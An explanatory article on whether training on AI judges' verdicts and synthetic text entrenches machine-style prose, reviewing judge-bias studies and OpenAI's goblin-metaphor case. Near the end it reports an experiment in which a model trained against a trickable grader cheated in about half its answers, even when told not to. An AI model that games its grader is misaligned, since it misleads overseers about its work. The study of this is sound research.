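# Does training on AI feedback and synthetic data entrench a preference for machine-style writing?

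## How AI feedback and synthetic data could reinforce a writing style

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its habits come from its training. People supplied most of the training material for the early chat assistants, in the form of web pages, example answers and ratings. Developers now hand much of this work to other models. Some models write training text, known as synthetic data. Others act as AI judges, which score a text or choose the better of two. Their verdicts are called AI feedback, and developers train new models on them.

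Machine style is the set of measurable habits that distinguish language models' writing from human writing, such as predictable wording, stock phrases, greater length and heavy formatting. If AI judges reward this style, the models they help train may use it more. Text from those models then helps train the next models, some of which will also serve as judges. Entrenchment is a preference for machine style that grows or sustains itself in this way across generations. A generation is one round of training partly on the outputs or judgments of earlier models. Whether such training changes how models write is a separate question from whether it changes what they prefer when they judge.

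### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining comes first and uses the most text. An algorithm goes through a huge collection of web pages, papers and code, and at each position it adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the token that came next slightly more probable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a collection of more than 32 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

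Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a number called a reward, and the algorithm makes high-reward answers more likely. If the answer is a program, a simple rule can set the reward based on whether the program passes its tests. For an essay, developers may use a reward model, which they have trained on preference data to score text.

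Good reward models are hard to build, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, warns that a poor one can greatly affect what the final model learns. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the model directly on pairs of answers, one of them marked as preferred. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the recipe of Olmo 3, a fully open model, lists 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 pairs for DPO.

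### One prompt through an AI-feedback pipeline

One training prompt in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) asks for an "engaging, creative, and original 1000 word short story". Suppose the model writes two stories. Story A is fluent and evenly paced, with many familiar phrases, while Story B is shorter and odder. An AI judge then has to score them. In that study, an expert grader that is too expensive to run throughout training first supplies critiques and scores. A model condenses these into a rubric, a written list of criteria, which a cheaper, weaker grader applies during training.

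Suppose the cheap grader gives A a 7 and B a 5. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, subtracts the group's average (here 6) and divides by the standard deviation (here 1), so A gets +1 and B gets −1. The update then makes A's tokens a little more probable in their contexts and B's tokens a little less probable in theirs.

The score of 7 doesn't separate the effect of A's plot from that of its phrasing, so the update strengthens both. Over thousands of prompts, features unrelated to the verdicts get stronger about as often as they get weaker, so the changes roughly cancel. But a feature that the verdicts favor even slightly keeps getting stronger.

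Many pipelines ask the judge for a choice instead of a score. The Bradley–Terry model, on which both reward-model training and DPO rest, connects the two. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the answers, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training a reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If a judge picks the machine-style answer 60% of the time when the two are otherwise equally good, the fitted gap is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41.

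That looks harmless, but training can magnify it. The usual objective seeks high reward and penalizes distance from the starting model, with a setting β for the strength of the penalty. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the best solution gives an answer y the probability

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where p₀(y) is its probability under the starting model. With β at 1, the judge's 60/40 lean multiplies the odds of the machine-style answer by 1.5. With β at 0.1 it multiplies them by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58. Real runs stop well short of this theoretical optimum. Still, a mild lean in a judge is compatible with a heavy one in the writer it trains.

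DPO solves the same equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. Any model's probabilities therefore define an implicit reward.

### From 2022 to present practice

Synthetic data and AI feedback, the two parts of the loop, both date from December 2022. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), a plain pretrained model writes tasks and their answers, a filter removes some of them, and the same model is then trained on the rest. This was attractive because people find it hard to invent varied tasks and need expertise to answer them. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), from the company Anthropic, people wrote a short list of principles, and AI feedback based on those principles replaced human labels of harmful answers. The method was aimed at harm and did not address prose style.

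Two years later the technique had spread to open-ended questions generally. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model gave feedback on its own answers to such questions by taking a majority vote over several of its verdicts. Voting raised its score on RewardBench, a test of judging ability, from 87.0 to 89.6.

*GLM-5* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes a reinforcement learning stage that covers writing, role-playing and translation, among other tasks. Rewards come from fixed rules, trained reward models and language models that write out evaluations. The report observes that optimization on purely model-generated responses tends to converge on "model-like" patterns, often verbose and formulaic, so the developers add answers by skilled human writers as stylistic anchors. This observation is their reason for a design choice, not an experimental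 result. It shows what experienced developers believe they have seen, but not how large the effect is or which part of the training causes it.

*DeepSeek-V4* goes further and uses the same network to write answers and to judge them on tasks that no rule can check. It replaces the conventional reward model with a generative one, which writes an evaluation of each answer against a rubric. Reinforcement learning improves both skills together, with only a small set of human annotations, and the developers report more robust scoring as a result. The design also matters for style, because any change to the writer's weights is also a change to the judge's.

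Training on synthetic text is just as routine. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, states that the example answers for SFT came from two earlier models, K2 and K2 Thinking, and from in-house expert models, and that the process included human annotation. Generative reward models then scored answers to general tasks on criteria including helpfulness and an appropriate level of detail.

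Little is known about how much of the reward for prose comes from AI judges at any one company. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the pipelines of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, and notes that developers often document them only in part.

Some developers take precautions. DeepSeek filters mass-produced and templated web pages out of its pretraining data. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses a judge prompt that forbids letting length, formatting polish or writing style affect the choice unless a rubric specifies them. This instruction suggests that researchers expect these features to bias judges, but only testing can show how far judges follow it.

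### Measuring machine style

The simplest way to measure machine style in an experiment is to count how varied the wording is. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared about eight million words of model text with the same amount of human text. The model text contained 46,260 distinct words, and the human text contained 122,758. Of the four-word sequences, 69% were distinct in the model text and 89% in the human text. The lower share in the model text is what heavy use of stock phrases would produce.

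The surprise score measures how predictable a text is to a model. It is the average negative log probability that the model gives each token. If every token had a probability of one half, the score would be 0.69; at one in twenty, it would be 3.0. Perplexity, a more common measure, is the exponential of the score, which is 2 and 20 in these examples. The score depends on the model as well as the text, so a passage that is predictable to one model may be less predictable to another.

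Model text also differs from human text in grammar and vocabulary, though the direction of the difference depends on the material. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which model text had a narrower vocabulary, simpler sentences, less negative emotion and fewer content words than human text. But *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found fewer stopwords (words like "the" and "of") in scientific prose that a model had paraphrased, which suggests denser text. Linguistic features explained 29% of the variance in that comparison.

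No fixed checklist works for every genre, and model text has to be compared with human text of the same kind. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) scores a model's text and a comparable human passage on established linguistic dimensions, then divides the average difference by the ordinary variation between one stretch of human text and the next. Spread matters as well as the average, because in the studies that *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) reviews, model texts varied less among themselves in sentence length and lexical diversity than human texts did.

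Models also differ in style. DeepSeek's evaluators complained that Claude Opus 4.6 frequently used simplistic bullet points and that Gemini 3.1 Pro let its own stylistic preferences override users' requests in Chinese writing. A model acting as a judge could therefore show self-preference, which is an extra preference for its own text, or a shared preference for machine text, which is a preference for model-written over human-written text regardless of which model wrote it, or both.

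### The four links of the loop

Entrenchment through judges requires all of the following:

1. AI judges favour machine style.
2. Training on their verdicts makes models write more of it.
3. Developers train later models on the resulting text.
4. Those later models, when they act as judges, favour machine style more than earlier models did.

To test whether AI judges favour machine style, researchers need pairs of texts with matching content, one written by a human and one by a machine. They need to show each pair in both orders, because some judges favour whichever text comes first. Experiments with human and machine descriptions of the same item use this design. Researchers also need people to rate the same pairs, because if people choose the machine text too, the judge may just be picking the better writing.

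Measuring the effect on writing would require a training experiment with a control. Researchers would train one copy of a model on the judge's verdicts and another on verdicts without the stylistic preference, then count the features of machine style in what each writes. Comparing a single model before and after training would be weaker evidence, since reinforcement learning might lengthen answers for reasons unrelated to the judge's preference.

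Some developers' reports document machine text in the training data of later models. Besides the Kimi case, *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 1.1 billion tokens of synthetic instruction data, reused from the earlier Tülu 3 project, in the 100-billion-token mix for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. That is 1.1% of the mix, and it is unclear whether a style survives such dilution. Small verbal habits sometimes seem to carry over to the trained model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that synthetic instructions mentioning a date cutoff were associated with models that invented cutoffs and opened answers with "As an AI language model...". The developers removed those instructions after noticing this correlation, but a controlled test would need to compare versions of the model trained with and without them.

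Measuring how judging changes between model generations requires earlier and later models to judge the same fixed pairs of texts, preferably by writers unrelated to either model. A difference between generations might still reflect size or general ability, so a stronger test would train some copies of one model on machine text and others on equivalent human text, then compare their verdicts.

Proof that models write in a more machine-like style cannot replace this last test, because writing a story and choosing between two stories are different tasks, even for the same model. Writing depends on the probabilities the model gives to words after a request for a story, while choosing depends on the probabilities it gives to "A" or "B" after a rubric and two finished texts. Training can change one without changing the other. For example, a model might learn to fill its answers with bullet points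 because a judge rewarded them, but still choose plain paragraphs when given a rubric for picking the answer that reads better.

There is a reasonable argument that a model's writing and judging should change together. By the DPO equation, a model that has become more likely to write in machine style now has a higher implicit reward for it. If its verdicts follow its own probabilities, so that it tends to favor unsurprising text, the change in its writing will carry over into its judging. But researchers calculate the implicit reward from the model's probabilities, while the verdict is what the model outputs when prompted to judge, and instructions or separate training as a judge can make the two differ. DeepSeek-V4's shared network makes some carry-over more plausible, but its training as a judge could correct a stylistic preference as easily as strengthen it.

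Machine style could spread even if judges' bias stayed constant, because they would push each new generation of models in the same direction. If the bias grew, the push would get stronger each time. In both cases, how far the style spreads depends on how much human text and judgment enters each round of training. A mathematical model of repeated training can make this relationship precise.

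## Language models choosing between human and machine descriptions

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges favor machine style. It used human-written descriptions of 109 products from a shopping site, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the open-weight models Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B each wrote their own versions of these texts. The same five models then acted as judges.

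For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, which kept the facts and removed the human phrasing. The writing model saw only that list and the product's title. For papers, the models read the full text without its abstract. The researchers told them to match the length of the human abstract, because they otherwise wrote two to three times as much. The film summaries are the least closely matched because the models received only a title and a year, so their summaries may differ from the human ones in content as well as style.

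*AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the study, gives the wording of the prompts. The judge had to recommend one product to a client, even if the two were "more or less functionally identical", or pick the one paper that belonged in a literature review. In the film experiment, it had to recommend a film to buy. The prompts did not ask which text was better written, but both texts in each pair described the same item, so the judge had little basis for choosing except the writing.

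Thirteen research assistants, six for each dataset, made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written each text. The machine texts they saw were all by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5.

| Items | Writer of the machine text | Models choosing it | People choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
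| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The models chose the machine text more often than people did in every case but the last, and the difference was largest for products. In the Bradley–Terry model, choosing GPT-4's product text 89% of the time corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.1 in its favor, and the human rate of 36% to a gap of about 0.6 against it. Fitting a reward model to the judges' choices instead of the people's would therefore push a writer toward GPT-4's style rather than away from it.

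Many verdicts also depended on the order of the texts. Llama took the first-listed product in 73% of trials, and GPT-4 did the same with films, while Qwen took the first-listed paper only 40% of the time. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so these order effects favor neither human nor machine text, but they do pull the rates toward 50%. A judge that took the first text in 80% of trials regardless of content, and picked the machine text in 90% of the rest, would have an overall rate of only 58%. The figures in the table may therefore understate the preference of some judges.

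### Was the machine text simply better?

In a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) suggested that human text, especially by amateurs, may be less polished than AI text even when the substance is the same. Yu also suggested that the models may be reacting to surface regularities of style without recognizing that an AI wrote the text.

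Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that researchers put a lot of effort into their abstracts. They also pointed out that they had defined bias as the amount by which the models' preference for machine text exceeds people's, which already subtracts any quality that people can see. They accepted that the bias could be described in terms of style, but still considered it a mistake to treat prose style as evidence about a product. Yu's point about style is not an objection to entrenchment, since the loop requires only that judges react to style.

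The objection that models chose GPT-4's text for its quality is harder to dismiss, and the answer differs by dataset. People chose GPT-4's product descriptions only about a third of the time, so quality, at least as those people judged it, can't explain why models chose them 89% of the time. For papers and films, people also leaned toward GPT-4's text, so some of the models' preference may be for better writing. Models still chose GPT-4's text more often than people did, by 17 percentage points for papers and 12 for films.

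Those smaller gaps are uncertain because each dataset had only six people, so one person whose rate differs from the others' by 30 points moves the average by 5. How undecided answers are counted also matters. In the 2024 version, people chose GPT-4's abstract 167 times, chose the human abstract 88 times and had no preference 24 times. Laurito and colleagues included the undecided answers in the human total, which gives 60%, but excluded invalid answers from the models' total. Without the undecided answers, the human rate is 65%. If the 2025 rates follow the same rule, about 5 of the 17 points for papers come from the counting. The researchers call the human comparison preliminary. It is strong enough to support the result for products, but probably not to settle the other two.

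### Own text or any model's text

The judges might have favored machine text in general, or each might have favored its own. Because the same five models wrote and judged, the results can separate the two. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt them from the public records, which hold 21,828 valid trials. Each dataset gives a five-by-five table, in which the entry y_ij is the share of trials where judge j chose writer i's text over the human text. Żatuchin fitted

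y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ·[i = j] + e_ij

Here μ is a baseline, a_i is the extra appeal of writer i's text to every judge, b_j is judge j's general lean toward machine text, and e_ij is noise. The bracket equals 1 when judge and writer are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ is the own-model premium. In a complete table, γ is the average of the five entries where a model judges its own text, minus the average of the other twenty. For products, γ is 0.788 − 0.775 = 0.013.

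To test whether chance could produce such a premium, Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as "self" for each writer in all 120 possible ways. The premium pooled over the three datasets was +0.019, and 17 of the 120 assignments gave a premium at least that large (p = 0.14). The premium was slightly negative for papers and largest for films, at +0.054 (p = 0.07). The entries varied about four times as much as random sampling of trials would predict, so the individual trial was the wrong unit of analysis. Treating every trial as independent would have made the pooled premium look highly significant.

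All five model judges chose GPT-4's product text over the human text in 77% to 95% of trials, 41 to 59 points more often than humans did (36%). This shared preference is far larger than any extra preference the judges had for their own model's text. The design had a 97% chance of detecting an extra preference of 5 points, but could have missed one below about 4 points.

Order effects don't seem to be hiding a preference by Llama for its own text either. Llama chose its own product descriptions over the human ones 19.5 points less often than the other judges did, but the order in which the descriptions appeared was enough to decide 72% of Llama's verdicts, compared with 26% of the other judges'. Among pairs where a judge made the same choice in both orders, Llama chose its own text about 2 points more often than the others did.

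Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business. The counts are public, so others can check the calculation. The result covers only five models, none newer than 2024, on one kind of task, which is a more serious limit. A hiring experiment did find self-preference, with models preferring their own résumés both to human ones and to those of other models, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025). Żatuchin also cites a study of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, in which eight favored their own text and nine disfavored it. Self-preference seems to vary a lot with the model and the task.

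A preference shared by all judges is more troublesome for the loop than each judge's preference for its own text. If judges favored only their own text, a developer could avoid the problem by using another company's judge, or reduce it by using a panel. For example, if five judges each add 10 points only to their own model's text, averaging their scores reduces each model's gain to 2 points. But if all five share a lean of 10 points, it remains 10 points after averaging. A shared lean would also push rival companies' models in a similar direction, even if no company used its own model as a judge. The tables don't identify which features of the prose the judges all prefer, so this evidence doesn't support a more specific claim about that direction.

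### Predictability as an explanation

The leading explanation is that judges favor text they can easily predict. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so one model's writing may be fairly predictable to another. Judges could then share a preference for machine text without recognizing its author.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) first measured self-preference on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers by two models. When people preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 as a judge agreed 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight judges, three of which had negative differences.

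This does not necessarily contradict Żatuchin's result, because the measure does not subtract the appeal that GPT-4's text has for judges in general (the a_i above). If every judge overrates GPT-4's answers, GPT-4 will appear to favor itself.

Wataoka and colleagues calculated how predictable each answer was to the judge and grouped the pairs of answers by the difference. Within each group, they compared how often the judge chose a given answer with how often people did. Four of the six open models in the main test favored the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, and so did the newer Llama models in a follow-up. For those four, the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. Each judge's own answers were also more predictable to it, on average, than other models' answers. Self-preference may therefore result from a general preference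 for predictable text.

This test leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because its perplexities were not available. The evidence is also correlational. Predictable answers may share other features, such as a clear structure, and the comparison with humans controls only for features that people value as much as the AI judges do. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) estimates the causal effect of perplexity on retrievers, a related kind of system that uses language models to score a document's relevance to a search. Lower perplexity raised the scores, and the effect was weak but statistically significant in most tests. This makes the explanation more plausible for AI judges but does not prove it, because retrievers are not chat models with a rubric.

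Models wrote all the answers in Chatbot Arena, so the experiment can't show that predictability accounts for the gap between human and machine descriptions. But it is closer to actual training, where a judge usually compares two answers by the same model, with no human alternative. If the judge leans toward the more predictable answer, that is enough to push the model being trained toward more predictable writing. Whether training creates this lean is a separate question. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) found that post-training barely changed it in two small model families.

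### Scoring short stories

Predictability is less clearly a virtue in creative writing. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum and 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 people and one AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who wrote them.

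People gave the human stories 3.16 for creativity and the machine stories 3.27, a difference well within chance. They rated the machine stories significantly higher on only two of the eleven qualities, authenticity and elaboration. The judge, Llama 3.3, scored the machine stories higher on all eleven. For novelty, it gave the machine stories 4.90 and the human stories 4.20, while people gave them 3.18 and 3.03. Because Llama 3.3 had written none of these stories, the result fits a shared preference for machine text better than it fits self-preference, the term Tutone and colleagues use.

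The judge's scores on every quality, including surprise and originality, fell as perplexity rose. Across all 200 stories, that could happen because the machine stories were more predictable and scored higher. But among the human stories alone, the judge still tended to give less predictable ones lower scores. Among the machine stories, the relationship was very weak and in the opposite direction, but nearly all of them had top marks, so there was little variation to explain. People also rated predictable stories slightly higher.

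This comparison is less controlled than the one with products. The human and machine stories answered different prompts, and each story had only about two human ratings. Most raters were native Italian speakers, and those who read in Italian saw the human stories in a translation by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which may have blurred the difference in style.

Tutone and colleagues warn of a "self-reinforcing feedback loop" if developers train on such verdicts. But their judge gave every machine story exactly 5 for creativity, and identical scores provide no training signal to an algorithm that rewards only differences within a group of answers. A judge can therefore strongly prefer machine stories to human ones while putting almost no pressure on a model that already writes like a machine. A finer scale or a forced choice between two stories might restore that pressure.

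### When the judge is told who wrote the text

Labels naming the author reverse the preference. Haverals and Martin (*The Human-Authorship Halo*, 2026) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells one anecdote in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own versions. 556 people and 13 models chose which passage better matched the named style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.

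| Judges | No labels | GPT-4's text labeled as AI | GPT-4's text labeled as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Changing the label shifted how often people chose GPT-4's text by 13.7 percentage points, and how often models chose it by 34.3. The effect persisted with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". In a second experiment, with 14 models as both writers and judges, the shift was 25.8 points. *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors* (Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora, 2026) likewise found a bias toward human authorship.

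In the unlabeled column, the models showed no preference for machine text, and people chose it slightly more often than the models did, so such a shared preference is evidently not universal. The judges were matching passages to an unusual style, such as Cockney or a sonnet, and the human-written passages came from a published translation of a celebrated author. Either difference from the product experiment could explain the result.

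The penalty for an AI label is unlikely to limit the feedback loop, because a judge in an ordinary training run compares two answers with no author named. Even if the developer labeled them, both would usually carry the same label, and the penalty would cancel out.

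## OpenAI's goblin metaphors: a rewarded habit carried into later models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) describes what happened when a developer trained on a preference. Comparisons of fixed pairs of texts can't show this, though they can reveal what judges favor. Over several releases, ChatGPT's answers contained more and more metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward that favored it, then found the same words in the data it had used to train a newer model.

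### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. It does not report how common either word was before the launch, and it did not find the level especially alarming at the time.

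A few months later, users and staff noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI looked at which responses mentioned goblins. ChatGPT let people choose a personality, which works through a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and called for "playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

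The prompt's request for playful language could explain part of this difference without any special training. But a fixed prompt can't explain why mentions kept rising from one model to the next, so OpenAI examined the rewards it had used to teach the personality.

### Auditing the reward

OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task without either word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

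Comparing answers to the same task avoids errors caused by differences between tasks. A task about a fantasy game will produce goblins whatever the reward, and if such tasks also happened to earn high scores, a correlation across all tasks would make the reward appear to favor goblins even if it didn't.

OpenAI does not state how many datasets it checked or how large the difference in scores was. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them favoring the creature words. If each dataset were equally likely to lean either way, at least 16 of 21 would favor those words only about 1.3% of the time, and a 76.2% share would be even less likely with more datasets. But the audit covered more than one reward. Among twenty rewards that neither favored nor disfavored the creature words, there would be almost a one-in-four chance that at least one looked this lopsided. The stronger reason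 to believe the result is that the Nerdy personality was already the main source of goblins in users' conversations.

The comparison doesn't show that the reward favored the words themselves. Answers with goblins in them were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favor playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and rescoring the answer, but it reports no such test. The distinction makes little difference to what the model learns, because the training update makes everything in a high-scoring answer more likely, including "goblin".

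### Spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit was spreading, it tracked how often the creature words appeared during training with and without the prompt. Mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. For example, if the rate with the prompt rose from 1% to 5%, the rate without it might rise from 0.1% to 0.5%.

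This pattern is plausible given how language models work. The same weights produce the answers under every personality, and the system prompt is only more input text. A model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities with an exponential. If training adds a constant c to the score of "goblin" in every context, the word's probability grows by a factor of about exp(c) in each of them, as long as that probability is small. Its relative growth would therefore be about the same under every personality.

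The changes in ChatGPT itself were much less even. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives figures from OpenAI's chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2:

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient | Fell |
| Professional | Fell |

Mentions rose about 40-fold under Nerdy and 1.6-fold under the default personality. OpenAI does not explain why this differs so much from what it saw during training. Users' conversations differ from training tasks, and later training may have weakened the habit under some prompts. The order of the personalities suggests that the habit spread most to prompts that also invite a playful tone, although Quirky and Friendly may have had their own rewards favoring creatures.

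OpenAI's evidence for the spread is observational. The company does not report training a second copy of the model without the Nerdy reward, which would have shown how often the model mentions goblins without it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran controlled experiments on the same habit in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They prompted a model to include the word "Goblin" in its answers to a wide range of requests, then used those answers for supervised fine-tuning, with the same system prompt in every training example. Afterward, they counted mentions of goblins under that prompt and under others.

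When Zhao and colleagues trained the models with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. Qwen used the word in 56.0% of answers under the training prompt and 39.4% under other prompts, and Llama in 60.1% and 50.5%. But when the training prompt described a "Playful Mentor", which sounds much like OpenAI's Nerdy, the habit mostly stayed confined to that prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others.

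They attribute the difference to how closely the training prompt resembles the model's default state. For each prompt, they averaged the model's internal activations over 10,000 web texts and measured the distance from the average with no added system prompt. Across 120 fine-tuned models, spanning 15 prompts and four behaviors, habits tended to spread less when this distance was greater, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. They also replaced parts of the trained models' activations with those of the model before fine-tuning. Habits that had spread widely depended more on activations at the marker that opens the assistant's reply, which is the same in every conversation, while habits that had stayed narrow depended more on activations at the system prompt.

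By this account, a goblin habit learned under a distinctive Nerdy prompt should have stayed more confined to that prompt than it did. Earlier training may partly explain why it spread. When Zhao and colleagues first taught the habit without a system prompt and then taught it again under other prompts, the gap between the training prompt and the rest fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Some of that fall occurred simply because the first round had already taught the habit everywhere. But goblin training also made a different behavior, sycophancy, spread more widely when they taught it afterwards. OpenAI's models went through many rounds of training, and "goblin" was already becoming more common by GPT-5.1.

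The type of training may also matter. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, while the goblin experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Separately, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that the model could trick. After training, the model cheated in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly prohibited cheating. Cheating is not a verbal tic, but the result shows that a rewarded behavior can spread to prompts very different from the one used in training.

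### From model outputs to GPT-5.5's training data

OpenAI describes the route from the reward to later training as a loop with five steps:

1. A reward favors playful style.
2. Some of the answers that earn it contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in rollouts, the answers that the model writes during reinforcement learning.
4. Developers use some of these rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
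5. The model that learns from them produces the word more readily.

In the fourth step, the model learns the habit differently, because supervised fine-tuning trains it on every word of an example, regardless of why the example was chosen. Suppose a developer keeps an answer because it correctly explains why a program crashes, and the answer blames "a goblin in the cache". The next model then learns both the explanation and the goblin metaphor, even without a reward for mentioning creatures. If the developer has removed the Nerdy prompt from the example, the new model learns to use the word in ordinary conversation. OpenAI does not say whether its examples kept the prompt.

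OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, the next model after GPT-5.4 in its account, and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics of the same kind, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't say how many examples it found, so their share of the data is unknown. Still, the finding connects a particular habit of earlier models with the text used to train a later one, a link that developers' reports usually leave vague.

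GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy conversations out of the comparison. OpenAI's explanation is that it had started training GPT-5.5 before anyone found the cause, and by then the words were already in the training data.

The increase could have come from the inherited examples, from a reward that was still active, or from both. A model that never launched with a personality may have been trained on that personality's reward, and OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5 was. OpenAI also has not reported training a copy of the model with the inherited examples filtered out, which would show how much they contributed.

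The increase itself has some outside confirmation. The forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Arena plotted creature words in its own traffic, without using any instruction against mentioning creatures, and saw the same trend across GPT models.

The post's author had less success reproducing the habit. In ten conversations per model about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. The author, writing before OpenAI published its explanation, took this as evidence that the habit was not a training artifact. But the test was too small to support that conclusion. If a model mentions goblins in 5% of its answers, ten answers will contain none about 60% of the time, even though the habit would be obvious across millions of conversations. The prompts were also short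 and direct, whereas OpenAI's staff had noticed the creatures in unprompted metaphors, especially during coding work.

### The repairs and later models

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 dropped. Nerdy conversations had accounted for two-thirds of the mentions, so ending them eliminated most goblin mentions in ChatGPT without changing the model's weights.

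For future models, OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favored mentions of creatures and filtered the training data. According to an OpenAI post on X, the filter targeted creatures that appeared "in irrelevant contexts", which would leave in a question about frogs or a story about trolls.

Both came too late for GPT-5.5. OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and the company added an instruction never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that people found the instruction in Codex after GPT-5.5's release, and that the resulting public discussion apparently prompted OpenAI's explanation. PC Gamer called the instruction a "band aid solution", which is fair for GPT-5.5, because it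 suppresses the words without removing the tendency. OpenAI also published a command for users who want to switch the instruction off.

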